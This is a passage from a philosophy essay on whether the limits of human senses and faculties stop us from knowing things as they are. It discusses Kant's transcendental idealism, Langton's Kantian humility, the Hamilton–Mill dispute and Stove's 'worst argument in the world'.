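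Bacon's best response is a comparison with drawing. Few people can draw a straight line freehand, but almost anyone can do it with a ruler. Although unsteady hands also made the ruler, people can make accurate tools without already having accurate ones. Nineteenth-century engineers, for example, made flat metal plates with no flat plate to copy. They worked three plates against each other and corrected them until each fitted both of the others. They used three because two plates can fit each other when one is slightly hollow and the other slightly domed, which is impossible when all three must fit one another.

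The engineers succeeded because their errors showed up as a bad fit. Bacon's method offers no protection against an error that affects every comparison in the same way, because such an error would never show up. But Sextus' animals give us no evidence that we make such an error, since his argument starts from conflicts between appearances and this error would never produce one.

### Sharper eyes and the absolute conception

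By the end of the seventeenth century, microscopes had made Bacon's low opinion of instruments look doubtful. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), imagined a man with "microscopical eyes", far sharper than the best microscope. Such a man would come nearer to seeing the fine structure of bodies, but he would live in a different world from other people and could hardly talk with them about colours. He might not be able to bear daylight. If he saw the particles of a clock's spring but could not take in the dial, he could not tell the time by it. Locke concluded that God had given us senses suited to the business of living, and that sharper ones would serve us less well.

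This illustrates the selection claim well, because it shows that a creature might gain one kind of knowledge only by losing another. Locke was fairly pessimistic about our ever knowing the inner structure of things, but his own example of blood suggests a more hopeful view. Blood looks red all through to the naked eye, but a good microscope shows red globules floating in a clear liquid.

We have a reason to prefer the microscope's view of blood to the naked eye's, although Sextus would say that we have two appearances and no impartial judge. The microscope shows globules too small for us to see separately, which explains why blood looks red all through to the naked eye, whereas nothing in the naked eye's view explains the globules. This reason does not depend on the microscope's view being the human one, and if anything that view comes less naturally to us.

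The English philosopher Bernard Williams developed this idea into an ideal in *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978). He argued that if two observers have different pictures of the same thing, and each picture contains some knowledge, there must be a wider picture that includes both observers and explains how each came to see things as they do. The wider picture may turn out to be partial too, and need a still wider one to explain it. Williams called the end point of this process the *absolute conception* of the world. It would describe the world as it is regardless of who observes it, in concepts that any inquirer could come to use, whatever its senses were like, so it would leave out yellow, though it might include wavelength.

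The case of the mathematician Nicholas Saunderson is some evidence that knowledge can be independent of a particular sense. He lost his sight as an infant and lectured on optics at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century. Presumably he did not know what yellow looks like, but he could teach sighted students how lenses bend light. Because he shared his students' human understanding, his case does not show that an inquirer with a different kind of mind would arrive at the same optics. Williams' claim that any inquirer could is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it.

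Williams himself raised the main difficulty with describing this independent world. If we use our present concepts, we seem to have only one more human picture, but if we call it whatever all the pictures represent, we have said almost nothing about it. He answered that we can pick out the concepts that depend least on our own peculiarities.

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, doubted that the absolute conception could do what Williams wanted, which was to explain how different creatures come to picture the world as they do. Putnam argued that the idea of picturing or meaning something may not be expressible in the language of physics. This is a problem for the complete ideal, but less so for particular corrections, because we can explain why blood looks red all through without a general theory of how minds represent things.

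### The tick

Jakob von Uexküll, the biologist who gave us the word *Umwelt*, considered the question from the animal's point of view. The best-known example in his *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) is a female tick, which has no eyes and, he says, cannot hear. She uses her light-sensitive skin to climb to the tip of a twig, where she waits for a mammal and responds to only three signals from her surroundings.

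A tick waiting on a twig lets go when she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off. The touch of hair then makes her run about until she finds a bare patch of skin, where the warmth makes her bore in and drink. In experiments, ticks drank liquids other than blood through a membrane as long as the temperature was right, and Uexküll concluded that the tick has no sense of taste. The mammal's other features, such as its colour, are not part of her Umwelt, the world as she perceives it.

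Biologists have since corrected some of this. Ticks usually grab animals that brush past them rather than dropping from above, and they also respond to other signals, including the carbon dioxide in an animal's breath. But both the original account and these corrections concern only the selection claim.

Uexküll, who admired Kant, held that every animal constructs its own space and time. He reported that a laboratory in Rostock had kept ticks alive for eighteen years without food, and he suggested that time stands still for a tick while it waits. The ticks' survival is evidence about their bodies, which use very little energy, but we can't conclude anything definite from it about how time seems to them, or whether it seems any way at all.

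Uexküll also said that what we think of as the animal's surroundings is just our own human Umwelt. If so, a biologist watching a tick is in the same position as the tick, only with a longer list of signals. This would support the ignorance claim, but his own example suggests otherwise. Uexküll could explain why a warm membrane fools a tick because he knew about the membrane, the mammal and the tick's senses, while the tick knows nothing comparable about him. Some other creature could quite possibly explain our mistakes in the same way, but we would need a reason to think that we could never learn to explain them ourselves.

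We can sometimes learn to correct for the limits of our senses. In 1801 the German physicist Johann Ritter spread sunlight into a spectrum and let it fall on paper soaked in silver chloride, which darkens in light. The paper darkened most just beyond the violet end, where he could see no light. Ritter had discovered ultraviolet, which bees can see.

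## Kant on space, time and other possible kinds of knower

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that space and time themselves come from us. If he was right, no instrument could correct for them, because people read every instrument in space and at a time. Ritter relied on his perception of space even to work around a limit of his eyes, since he had to see where his paper darkened most. Kepler's correction of the orbit of Mars likewise depended on where the planet was and when.

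In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguishes two faculties. *Sensibility* is our capacity to receive impressions from things that affect us. It gives us *intuitions*, Kant's term for direct awareness of particular things, such as this petal. *Understanding* gives us concepts, such as "petal", which apply to many things. Human knowledge needs both, since a concept gives us knowledge only when the senses supply something for it to apply to.

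Kant then divides what sensibility gives us. He starts with the perception of a body and takes away both what the understanding thinks about it, such as that it is a substance, and what sensation contributes, such as its hardness and colour. The body's size and shape are left. Sensations are the "matter" of what we perceive, and a *form of intuition* is the order in which we receive them. Human beings have two such forms. Space orders the things we perceive as outside us, and time orders everything we are aware of, including our own thoughts. Kant reasons that the order of our sensations cannot itself be a sensation, so it must already be in the mind.

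This argument skips a step. Mattey, in *Critique of Pure Reason Lecture Notes*, observes that Kant treats the form as something *in which* we place sensations, when it might be only a pattern we find in them. Three pebbles, for example, can lie in a row without a mind arranging them that way. Kant needs a further argument, and his best-known one starts from geometry.

### The argument from geometry

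The argument has five steps:

1. We know truths of geometry that are necessary, that have no exceptions, and that do not follow from the meanings of words.
2. Neither experience nor the analysis of concepts could teach us such truths.
3. So we must have an awareness of space that comes before our perception of any object in it.
4. We can have this awareness only if space is the form in which we receive objects.
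5. So space does not belong to things in themselves.

One of Kant's examples is that two straight lines cannot enclose a space. This truth is not contained in the ideas of "two" and "straight line" in the way that "unmarried" is contained in the idea of a bachelor. To see it, we have to draw the lines, at least in imagination. Measuring real lines would not be enough, because it would show only that nobody had yet found two that enclosed a space.

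In the fourth step, Kant argues that we can be sure every object we perceive will obey geometry because we receive them all through one form. If shapes belonged to things independently of us, on his view, we would have to wait and see what shapes they had. Similarly, a cook who sets every jelly in the same square mould knows that the next one will be square before she turns it out, whatever its flavour. She could not know this about a jelly that somebody else had set.

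He called this doctrine *transcendental idealism*. On this view, the objects we know in space and time are *appearances*, meaning things as they appear to beings who sense them as we do. We know nothing of what things are like in themselves, and sharper senses would not change that. Kant holds the ignorance claim because he holds a particular version of the contribution claim. The Australian philosopher David Stove accused him of a much cruder argument, that we cannot know things as they are because we know them through our faculties, but the argument from geometry does not take that form.

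In everyday terms, a rainbow is an appearance and the raindrops are what is really there. In Kant's sense the raindrops are appearances too, because they have shapes and positions. He did not mean that the world we see is an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Idealism*, he thought that scientists can discover that things are quite different from how they look, but that what they discover is always more appearance. With a spectrophotometer, scientists can therefore correct our view of silverweed in the everyday sense, but they learn nothing about the flower in itself.

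Kant warned readers not to illustrate his view of space with colours. A rose's colour can vary from one person to another, and we can still learn a great deal about the rose. But he thought that space is the same for all of us, and that we could not perceive anything as outside us without it.

### Cause and the other categories

Kant gives a parallel account of the understanding. He lists twelve concepts, the *categories*, which he thinks we do not get from experience, including the concept of cause. If the sun causes a stone to grow warm, the warmth *had* to follow, by a rule without exceptions. But we observe only that stones usually grow warm in the sun. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had concluded that the necessity is nothing more than our habit of expecting the warmth.

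Kant borrowed the legal term "deduction" for a proof that we are entitled to use a concept such as cause and effect. He grants that, for all he has shown so far, things might reach our senses in such confusion that nothing in them matched that concept. But he argues that we would then have no experience of objects. We need the categories to think of anything as an object, so whatever we can experience as an object must conform to them.

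His best illustration comes later in the *Critique*. Someone who looks over a house may see the roof first and the door second, but she could have looked in the opposite order, so she does not conclude that the roof existed before the door. Someone who watches a ship drift downstream cannot choose to see it farther downstream first. Kant argues that we can tell a real sequence of events from a sequence of glances only if we assume that a rule governs the order of the events, which means assuming that they have causes.

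The English philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1966 that this argument proves much less than Kant wanted. If the ship moved downstream, an observer must see it higher up before she sees it lower down, but it does not follow that anything made the ship move.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the categories apply to what we can experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* explains that in 1770 Kant still believed that the understanding, unlike the senses, could know things as they are. He gave up this view in the *Critique*, where he held that thought has to work on what the senses supply.

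Scholars disagree about whether the categories provide a separate reason for idealism. Westphal argues in *Kant’s Transcendental Deduction of the Categories* that Kant's deduction is sound and does not depend on transcendental idealism. That seems possible, because even if people cannot experience a world without thinking in terms of causes, it does not follow that they put the causes there.

### Why Kant did not think the categories were implanted

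In the second edition of the *Critique* (1787), Kant rejected a simpler explanation of why we think in terms of causes, which is that our maker built us to think this way and also made a world that works this way. The biologist Konrad Lorenz later offered a version of this explanation with evolution in place of the maker.

Kant argued that if the concept of cause were merely implanted in us, we could not say that an effect has to follow its cause, only that our make-up prevents us from thinking otherwise. He added that this is exactly what the sceptic wants.

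Suppose that everyone were born expecting bad luck after seeing a magpie, and that our maker had arranged for bad luck to follow every time. The expectation would always be correct. But a sceptic could point out that our inability to give it up is no reason to believe it.

Kant's claim about causes is supposed to hold for any experience of objects, so this passage counts against reading him as a psychologist who reports how human minds happen to work, as Hamilton and Mill tended to do.

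Kant admits that nobody can explain why our forms of intuition are space and time and not some others, so the necessity of geometry seems to depend on how we happen to be made. Bertrand Russell raised this objection in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He argued that our nature is a fact about the world like any other, and we cannot be certain that it will stay the same, so it cannot explain our certainty that two and two will still make four tomorrow.

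Kant could answer that geometry is true of the objects we perceive through our present form of intuition, and would remain true of those objects even if that form changed. This is correct, but it gives us no reason to expect that tomorrow's experience will fit geometry.

### Animals, aliens and God

In Norman Kemp Smith's translation of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant writes that we can speak of space "solely from the human standpoint". Soon afterwards he says that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions as we do. Near the end of his discussion of space and time, he adds that all finite thinking beings may share these forms of perception with us, but that we have no way to tell.

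Kant treated other kinds of knower as more than a logical possibility. Tolley (2022), in *The Concept of Humanity in Kant's Transcendental Philosophy*, shows that Kant allowed for inhabitants of other planets both in his early writings and in the *Critique*. On Tolley's reading, these beings could have an understanding and reason like ours but would differ from us in their sensibility.

By contrast, Kant denied that other animals on Earth have understanding and reason, but he seems to have thought that they arrange their perceptions in space, as we do. Tolley notes scattered remarks to this effect. If so, a bee and a person would see different colours in silverweed but both perceive its petals side by side.

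A third kind of knower, an intuitive intellect, would have no senses. Our intuition is passive, because a thing must exist and affect us before we can be aware of it. An intuitive intellect would bring things into existence by being aware of them. Tolley explains that it would not need to compare cases and form concepts, because it would grasp everything at once. Kant thought only God could have such an intellect. He did not claim to know what it would be like, or even whether it exists, but the idea gives some content to the phrase "things in themselves", since these are what it would know.

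Kant says that our way of perceiving is certainly the same for every human being, though he offers little argument for this certainty. Tolley's reading suggests an argument. If a particular form of sensibility distinguishes human beings from other rational animals, then it is close to true by definition that all humans share it. This would not settle whether every member of our biological species has that form, which seems to be a question for experiment.

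Kant has better reasons for limiting his claim to human beings. We discover the form of our own perception by reflection, for example by noticing that we can imagine empty space but cannot imagine there being no space. We cannot do this for a Martian. Nor can we work out the form of its perception from the idea of having senses, because that idea implies only that things affect the Martian, not how it orders what it senses.

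Kant held that the categories apply more widely than space and time, to any thinker that has to put together what its senses deliver, whatever the form of those senses. He would therefore expect Martian scientists to look for causes even if they did not perceive anything in space. God would have no use for the concept of cause, because God does not have to put together what senses deliver.

This does not make truth relative. The sentence "All things are side by side in space" is true only of things as we perceive them. But Kant says it is valid universally and without limitation once we add that restriction: "All things, as we perceive them outside us, are side by side in space." A Martian who could not perceive space would be wrong to deny this restricted claim.

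### The neglected alternative

The last step of the argument from geometry is the least secure, because space might be both the form in which we receive things and a feature of the things themselves. The cook's mould gives any jelly a square shape, but a square block of butter dropped into it was already square. Hermann Pistorius raised a version of this objection, now known as the "neglected alternative", in the 1780s, and the German philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg made it famous in the nineteenth century.

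Mattey sets out Kant's reasoning in detail and finds its weak point in the premise that our awareness of space could represent a feature of things in themselves only if it came from that feature. This premise seems false. Someone can guess a stranger's birthday correctly with no information about it, but they have no reason to think the guess is right. Similarly, if our awareness of space does not come from things in themselves, it may still match them, but we have no reason to think that it does.

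The argument therefore supports the conclusion that we cannot know whether things in themselves are in space, though Kant often writes as if he had shown that they are not. The ignorance claim requires only the weaker conclusion, which is also easier to reconcile with it, because knowing that things in themselves are not in space would be knowing something about them.

Some of Kant's defenders reply that the objection overlooks what he meant by an intuition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that recent scholars look for an answer here. One version of the reply is that an intuition puts us in direct contact with its object. If we have an intuition of space before anything has affected us, its object must depend on us. Whatever order things in themselves may have, it would not be the space we intuit. But it could still be exactly like that space, and people who ask whether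 the world is really spatial would probably accept that as a yes.

Kant also argued indirectly that the world in space and time does not exist independently of our experience of it. If it did, it would either have had a beginning or have always existed, and he thought he could refute both. A world without a beginning would already have completed an infinite series of past states, which he took to be impossible. A world with a beginning would have started at some moment in empty time, with nothing to make it start then rather than earlier.

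This argument does not close the gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument arguably concerns the world *in* space and time, not what space and time are. The refutations are also doubtful. For instance, if time began with the world, there was no empty time before it.

### Curved space

Later work in geometry has undermined the first step. When Kant wrote, geometry meant Euclid's geometry. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai each published a consistent alternative, in which a line can have many parallels through the same point. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann described a much wider range of curved spaces. In some of them, two of the straightest possible lines meet twice and so enclose a space, as two lines of longitude do on a globe.

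The existence of these geometries does not refute Kant. He said that the truths of geometry do not follow from concepts, so he should have expected that people could deny one without contradicting themselves. Physics is a bigger problem for him because, according to Einstein's general theory of relativity, matter curves space and time. In 1979 astronomers found two images of a single quasar, a very bright and distant galactic centre, whose light reaches us by two routes around a galaxy in between. Each ray follows the straightest possible path, and the two paths enclose a region. Kant's own example of something experience could never overturn, that two straight lines cannot enclose a space, is therefore false of light.

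Kant wanted to explain how we can know in advance that the *objects* we perceive will obey geometry. A defender of Kant who says that Euclid's geometry still describes how we picture things, even if the physical world is different, gives up that knowledge. Mattey adds that, for all Kant tells us, our intuition of space might fit any of several geometries.

Some scholars, including Henry Allison, put more weight on Kant's arguments that do not mention geometry. One is that we could not learn about space by noticing that things are outside us and next to each other, because to notice this we must already perceive them in space. Mattey replies that we might get the general idea of space from the particular spaces we perceive. The argument is still plausible, since it is hard to say how a creature with no awareness of space could acquire one. But it shows only that we bring an awareness of space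 to our perception of things, which could be true whether or not the things are in space.

### Two worlds or two aspects

Kant's readers have never agreed about what an appearance is. The first published review of the *Critique*, by Christian Garve and J. G. H. Feder in 1782, took him to mean that physical objects are ideas in our minds, much as the Irish philosopher George Berkeley had held. Kant was furious, but he does repeatedly call the objects around us "mere representations", and most of his early readers understood him in the same way. On this *two worlds* reading, appearances exist in our minds, and things in themselves are separate objects behind them.

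The reading makes it hard to say what affects our senses. If appearances do, mental states produce the very sensations they contain. If things in themselves do, Kant is applying the concept of cause where he said it gives us no knowledge. Friedrich Jacobi raised this dilemma in 1787.

The distant past is also a difficulty for Kant's theory. An introduction entitled *Kant's Critique of Pure Reason* gives the example of a planet that was already about 5.9 billion kilometres from the sun long before there were any people. Kant's theory is supposed to allow for such facts. He could say that the planet belongs to the same space and time as the things we perceive now, and that the laws of nature connect it with them. This answer is easier to accept if a planet is more than an idea in a human mind.

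Since the 1980s many scholars have preferred a *two aspects* reading, which distinguishes between things as they appear to us and the same things apart from how they appear. Allison takes the two aspects to be ways of considering a thing, while others take them to be two sets of properties.

Critics object that the same planet would then be both in space and not in space. But things often have a property only in relation to something else. Hemlock, for example, is poisonous to people but not to quails, which is no contradiction. Perhaps a planet has a shape only in relation to knowers like us. However, shape does not seem to be that sort of property, and only Kant's arguments give us any reason to think it is.

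The choice of reading affects how we should compare different kinds of knower. On the two worlds reading, a human and a Martian with a different form of intuition would perceive different objects and would share only things unknown to both. On the two aspects reading, they would perceive the same things in different ways, as a person and a bee do when they look at the same flower.

### Langton's route to ignorance

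Rae Langton, in *Kantian Humility* (1998), finds in Kant an argument for the ignorance claim that does not depend on his theory of space. She takes things in themselves to be things as they are in their inner properties, which they would have even if nothing else existed. On her reading, Kant argues that we know a thing only by the way it affects us, and that its inner properties do not fix how it affects anything. So we cannot learn what the inner properties are from the effects.

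Kant's text partly supports her. He says that everything we learn through the outer senses consists of relations, such as where things are, how they move and the laws by which they move. He adds that nobody can know a thing in itself through relations alone.

Electric charge is a modern example. Physicists can say very precisely what an electron's charge does, such as repelling other electrons and attracting protons. If we ask what the electron is like in itself that makes it behave this way, they can only mention more things that it does.

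The second premise needs defending. On Langton's reading, Kant holds that things could have had the same inner properties but different powers, because God would have had to add the laws by which things act on one another. Even if this is true, the conclusion does not follow without further argument. For example, an infection does not determine whether a patient will have a fever, since some infections cause none, but a doctor can often infer an infection from a fever.

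Langton answers that doctors know what a fever indicates because they can detect infections in other ways, and so could find out how often the two go together. We have no other way to detect inner properties, because anything we used to detect them would have to affect us too. This seems right as long as the connection between inner properties and powers could have been different. Someone who thinks that an electron's inner nature is simply what makes it repel other electrons will deny that it could have been.

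The argument applies to any creature that has to be affected by a thing in order to know it, whether human, bee or Martian. It leaves intact our knowledge of how things act on us and on each other, so people could complete physics and still be ignorant, in Langton's sense, of things' inner properties. Some philosophers of physics go further and doubt that such properties exist.

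## Does knowing through our faculties mean not knowing things themselves?

Kant and Langton both rely on a theory to conclude that we cannot know things in themselves. Kant's theory is about space, and Langton's is about inner properties. Many people have thought that a shorter argument is enough. They say that we know things only through our faculties, so we know only how things affect us and never what they are like in themselves.

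Sir William Hamilton taught a version of this at Edinburgh for twenty years, and according to Grote his lectures permanently settled many students' views.

### Hamilton's three reasons

Hamilton gave three reasons for calling all our knowledge relative. We never know existence by itself, only particular ways of existing, such as being solid or coloured. We know these ways of existing only if they stand in some relation to our faculties. And our faculties modify whatever they present to us.

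The first reason concerns what philosophers call *substance*, the thing that has qualities. Hamilton says that "matter" is our name for a collection of appearances, such as shape, solidity, colour and heat. He thinks we cannot help believing that something has these qualities, but that apart from them it is "to us as zero". He says the same of the mind, because we are aware of our thoughts and feelings but not of what has them.

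It is hard to say what we are missing. Someone who knows that a table is oak, a metre high and on fire knows a good deal about it. If we ask what the table is apart from all its qualities, any answer would have to mention another quality. Langton's argument avoids this difficulty because the inner properties she thinks we cannot know are themselves qualities, and she explains why their effects do not reveal them.

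Hamilton's second reason is the selection claim. He illustrates it with an example from the Dutch philosopher Frans Hemsterhuis. Four travellers come to a block of marble with four inscriptions, and each can read only the one in his own language. The Greek learns about the siege of Troy, the Roman about the expulsion of the kings, the Persian about an oracle of Zoroaster, and the Jew about the Exodus. Each would be rash to conclude that the marble has no other meaning.

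That is good advice, but the Greek has read his own inscription correctly, and being unable to read Hebrew gives him no reason to doubt what he has learned about Troy. Hamilton seems to have seen this. He said that it matters less whether our knowledge is limited than whether it is pure, and that even ten thousand senses would leave us as ignorant of existence in itself as we are now.

So the ignorance claim has to rest mainly on the third reason, the contribution claim. Suppose, Hamilton says, that what the mind perceives when someone looks at a book equals twelve. The book contributes four, whatever lies between the book and the eye contributes four, and the eye contributes the last four. Anyone who credited the book with all twelve would be badly wrong. Hamilton adds that the mind contributes something too, and he thought working out the shares was the hardest and most important task of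 philosophy.

### Subtracting the shares

If we knew how much the eye and whatever lies between it and the book contribute to what we perceive, we could subtract their shares to find the book's. For example, if the total is twelve and each of those two shares is four, the book contributes the remaining four.

Mansel's *The Philosophy of the Conditioned* (1866), a defence of Hamilton, quotes a comparison that Mill used to make this point. The atmosphere bends starlight, so a star near the horizon looks about half a degree higher than it is. Astronomers find its true position by correcting for the bending. They can measure the bending because it is greatest at the horizon and disappears overhead, so they can track a single star across the sky and see how its apparent path is distorted.

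The eye's share is harder to find, because we cannot take the eye away and still see the book. But we can compare different eyes. Suppose a second person looks at the same book in the same light and perceives thirteen. The two people can tell that their eyes differ by one, but not that the eyes contribute four and five. The book might contribute eleven and the eyes one and two, and the totals would be the same. In general, we could add any amount to every book's share and subtract it from every eye's share without changing what anyone perceives.

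The two people can still know something about the books themselves, though not everything. If another book gives the first person fifteen in the same light, and her eye adds the same amount each time, then she knows that this book contributes three more than the first, whatever that amount is. This difference between the books does not depend on her eye.

Mansel compares perception to a salt formed from an acid and an alkali. Both are present in the salt, but each has changed the other. Likewise, the contributions of mind and object don't simply add up, so nothing we perceive comes from the object alone. He thinks we can still roughly tell them apart by attributing whatever is always present in perception, such as space and time, to the mind, and whatever varies to the object. But this doesn't tell us what either would be like without the other.

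In a later edition of his book, Mill replied that if we had only met the acid and the alkali combined in the salt, we could learn nothing about either from the salt. This goes too far, because chemists recognised fluorine from its compounds, and expected it to resemble chlorine, decades before Henri Moissan isolated it in 1886. They could do this because they had many compounds to compare, some with fluorine and some without. People can therefore learn about an ingredient they have never met by itself, as long as they can vary what it is combined with.

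The difficulty with Mansel's rule is that an ingredient present in every compound would be much harder to detect. Something may be present in all our perceptions because the mind puts it there or because all the things we perceive have it. All the food anyone has ever eaten had weight, for example, and nobody thinks the weight came from the eaters. The second possibility is the "neglected alternative" that Kant's critics raised about space.

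### Mill's charge against Hamilton

Mill's *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* contains a useful classification of what people mean by calling knowledge "relative". The book has few readers now, and *Mill on Hamilton’s Philosophy* reports that even people drawn to Mill's other philosophical writings do not think very highly of it.

Mill uses the example of an orange, explaining its yellow colour, softness, sweetness and roughly round shape as powers to give us certain sensations. On the most extreme view, which he associates with the followers of Berkeley and Hume, we have no reason to believe in anything except the sensations, which come in regular groups. On a more common view, an unknown thing causes them. Kant held one version of this view. Mill's father, James Mill, held another, in which we build the ideas of space, time and cause from sensations by association, as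 we come to connect things we often experience together.

A weaker view is that we perceive things as they are, but with some additions of our own. Mill compares this to having eyes that produce false colours. He allows that people who believe this can call some of our knowledge relative, but not all of it. The weakest views are two truisms, that we can know only what we have the power to know, and that our knowledge is relative to us because we are the ones who have it.

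Mill thought "relativity" was true and important in the sense that we know things only as causes of our sensations. He held this partly because he thought the word "know" can only mean that a thing affects the knower in some way. He also said that we have no evidence that a thing has an "inmost nature" that would explain everything else about it. His version of the claim that we do not know things themselves is much less disturbing than it first sounds, because there may be nothing in particular that we are failing to find out.

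He accused Hamilton of claiming to hold the important doctrine while holding only a truism. Hamilton accepted the traditional distinction between *primary qualities*, such as size and shape, and *secondary qualities*, such as colour and taste. In notes to his edition of the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, he wrote that we perceive primary qualities "as they are in bodies" and secondary qualities "as they are in us". If that is right, someone who sees that an orange is round knows something about the orange itself, and only its colour, taste and smell are relative to us in any serious sense.

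Hamilton added in a footnote that by knowing a thing "in itself" he meant only knowing it directly, not through a mental image. Mill answers that this leaves open the main question of whether we directly know an orange's own shape or only an effect the orange has on us.

Mansel replies that Hamilton's doctrine only looks like a truism, since it answers the real question of whether the mind changes what it receives or merely takes it in. To explain how Hamilton could also say that we perceive primary qualities in bodies, Mansel distinguishes an *object* from a thing in itself. An object is a thing as we perceive it, after the mind has modified it. Similarly, a horseshoe is iron that a smith has shaped, and someone can know horseshoes well without having seen iron ore. Mansel says that roundness belongs to an orange as an object, and that Hamilton never tried to decide whether it also belongs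 to the orange in itself.

The horseshoe example supports the ignorance claim less than Mansel needs it to. Someone who had seen iron only in horseshoes could still discover that it is heavy, that it rusts, and that magnets attract it. The same is true of iron that no smith has touched, such as the iron in meteorites.

Mansel's reading of Hamilton is doubtful too. Mansel tried to show that Hamilton was cautious about primary qualities by citing a passage in which Hamilton seems to side with Descartes, who said only that bodies have these qualities or at least may have them. Mill pointed out that Hamilton was discussing what Descartes and Locke were entitled to say given their shared assumption that we perceive only our own ideas, which Hamilton rejected. Mansel admitted the mistake. Mill also objected that Hamilton always described two things in perception, the mind and the real thing outside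 it, and never a third thing hidden behind the object.

Grote calls the inconsistency "manifest" and suggests that Hamilton may have believed both doctrines without noticing that they conflict. His evidence is that Hamilton argued for each with equal energy and without the qualifications we would expect from a writer trying to avoid a contradiction. This explanation is more convincing than Mansel's. The mistake would also have been easy to make, because the truism that we know things through our faculties is compatible with knowing an orange's shape as it is.

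### The worst argument in the world

In 1985 David Stove, who accused Kant of arguing from our faculties to our ignorance, held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, explains that Stove awarded half the marks for how bad an argument was and half for how many philosophers had endorsed it. Stove gave himself the prize for the argument that all our knowledge of a thing depends on its relation to us, on our way of perceiving or on our concepts, so what the thing is like in itself must remain unknown to us.

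Stove made fun of the argument by applying it to oysters. In his version, we can eat oysters only if they meet the physical and chemical conditions for being eaten, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Another philosopher, Alan Olding, summed up the argument as "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see."

Franklin thinks the argument is obviously invalid. A creature that was never wrong and never missed anything would still know things only through its faculties, because no mind has any other way to know them. The premise is therefore true even of a creature that knows things exactly as they are, so it cannot by itself show that we don't.

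The argument may seem better than it is because its premise, "We know things only through our faculties," has two meanings. It can mean that we use our faculties whenever we know something, which is a tautology from which nothing interesting follows. It can also mean that we only ever know how things appear to our faculties. It does follow from this second meaning that we don't know things themselves, but only because the premise already contains that claim. The argument will seem to prove something to someone who accepts the premise in its first meaning and then draws the conclusion from its second.

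Stove was especially interested in a version he found in Berkeley, who argued that nobody can think of a tree that exists unthought of, because anyone who tries is thinking of it. We can think *that* there are trees nobody has ever thought about, even though we can't think of a tree without thinking of it. Similarly, a painter standing in a desert can paint it with nobody in it.

Franklin finds a more recent example in the American philosopher Arthur Fine, who wrote that any information we get by interacting with things is information about "interacted-with-things". Franklin credits Alan Musgrave with noticing the importance of the hyphens, which make it sound as if we had learned about a special class of objects. But opening a letter doesn't make it a different letter, and the person who opens it learns what was already written in it.

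The joke about oysters is slightly unfair, because digestion does change an oyster. If knowing a thing changed it in the same way, we would have some reason to say that we never know it as it was. But the claim that knowing changes things is a further one, and it needs its own evidence.

Franklin also explains why we cannot conclude that our beliefs are wrong just because they have causes. When someone types 2 + 2 into a calculator and it displays 4, we can explain the result by describing the wiring. But the engineers chose that wiring because 2 + 2 is 4, so a full explanation needs the arithmetic too. If the calculator displayed 5, we would explain the result only by a fault in the wiring. Franklin thinks that brains are similar, and that describing how a brain reached a true belief does not rule out also explaining the belief by the fact that makes it true.

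This comparison shows that a physical process *can* produce results that match the facts, but not that our brains do. The engineers already knew arithmetic and could test the calculator against it, whereas nobody outside the human species has tested our brains in that way.

### Premises that would make the argument valid

Franklin grants that how we get from our experience to the world is a real question, but he objects to the claim that there is obviously no way to do it. A defender of the ignorance claim should therefore say what stops us, and there are several possible answers.

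The ignorance claim does follow from the premise that our faculties change everything they pass on in ways we can never discover. There is good evidence that our faculties contribute something to colours and tastes, but much less that we can never find out what they contribute. Astronomers have corrected for the atmosphere, and biologists can explain why silverweed looks plain to us and patterned to bees. As with Bacon's method, an error that was the same in every observation might escape us, but that possibility is not enough to establish the premise.

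A sceptic can argue from the mere possibility that our experience misleads us. Our experience would be exactly the same if a demon were producing all of it, so we cannot tell whether it shows us the world. Franklin calls this a serious argument, quite unlike the one that won the competition. To show that we do not know things themselves, it also needs the premise that we know something only if our experience rules out every alternative. That standard is so strict that a detective who has fingerprints, a confession and a film of the crime would not know who did it, since somebody could have faked all three.

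The usual reply to the sceptic is that real objects best explain our experience, just as atoms best explain *Brownian motion*, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in water. Franklin has some sympathy with this reply but calls our understanding of such reasoning "embarrassing". Berkeley thought that God gives us our experiences directly, and Franklin says that nobody can state precisely why this is a worse explanation than physical objects. So the sceptic's premise has some support, but the premise has little to do with the human constitution, because it would apply to any creature that has experiences.

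The American philosopher Richard Taylor offered a different reason for doubt. Franklin retells Taylor's story of a passenger who sees stones on a hillside that seem to spell out a welcome to Wales. If the passenger thinks natural causes put the stones there, she cannot also treat them as a reason to believe that she is entering Wales. Taylor argued that, in the same way, if our senses arose naturally, we cannot treat what they give us as a message about the world. He took this as a reason to believe that someone designed our senses, but a reader who does not believe in a designer could conclude that we should not trust them at all.

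However, we often learn from things that nobody intended as messages. A footprint in mud is good evidence that an animal passed by, because the animal's foot shaped the print. Stones that had rolled into place would be poor evidence about Wales, because Wales had nothing to do with how they landed. So Taylor's argument works only if our senses are more like the stones than the footprint. Whether they are depends partly on what evolution would be likely to produce.

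Kant's premise that space is only our way of perceiving would also fill the gap, as would Langton's premise that a thing's inner properties do not determine its effects. Langton's is probably better supported, since Kant's arguments leave open whether things themselves are also in space. Neither premise follows from the fact that we know things through our faculties, so each needs its own supporting arguments.

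### Knowing other minds in human concepts

People sometimes make the same kind of argument about minds, saying that we cannot know other minds as they are because we can think about them only in human concepts.

"Human concept" can mean a concept that humans have, or a concept that is true only of humans. In the first sense, the premise is a tautology, because any concept we use is one that we have. "Ultraviolet" is a human concept in this sense, yet it also describes what bees see. In the second sense, the conclusion follows, but the premise assumes what is in dispute. For example, the fact that humans thought of the word "memory" doesn't show that only humans have memory.

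The argument works only if we add that our concepts of mind contain something specifically human, that the other mind lacks it, and that we cannot remove it from those concepts.

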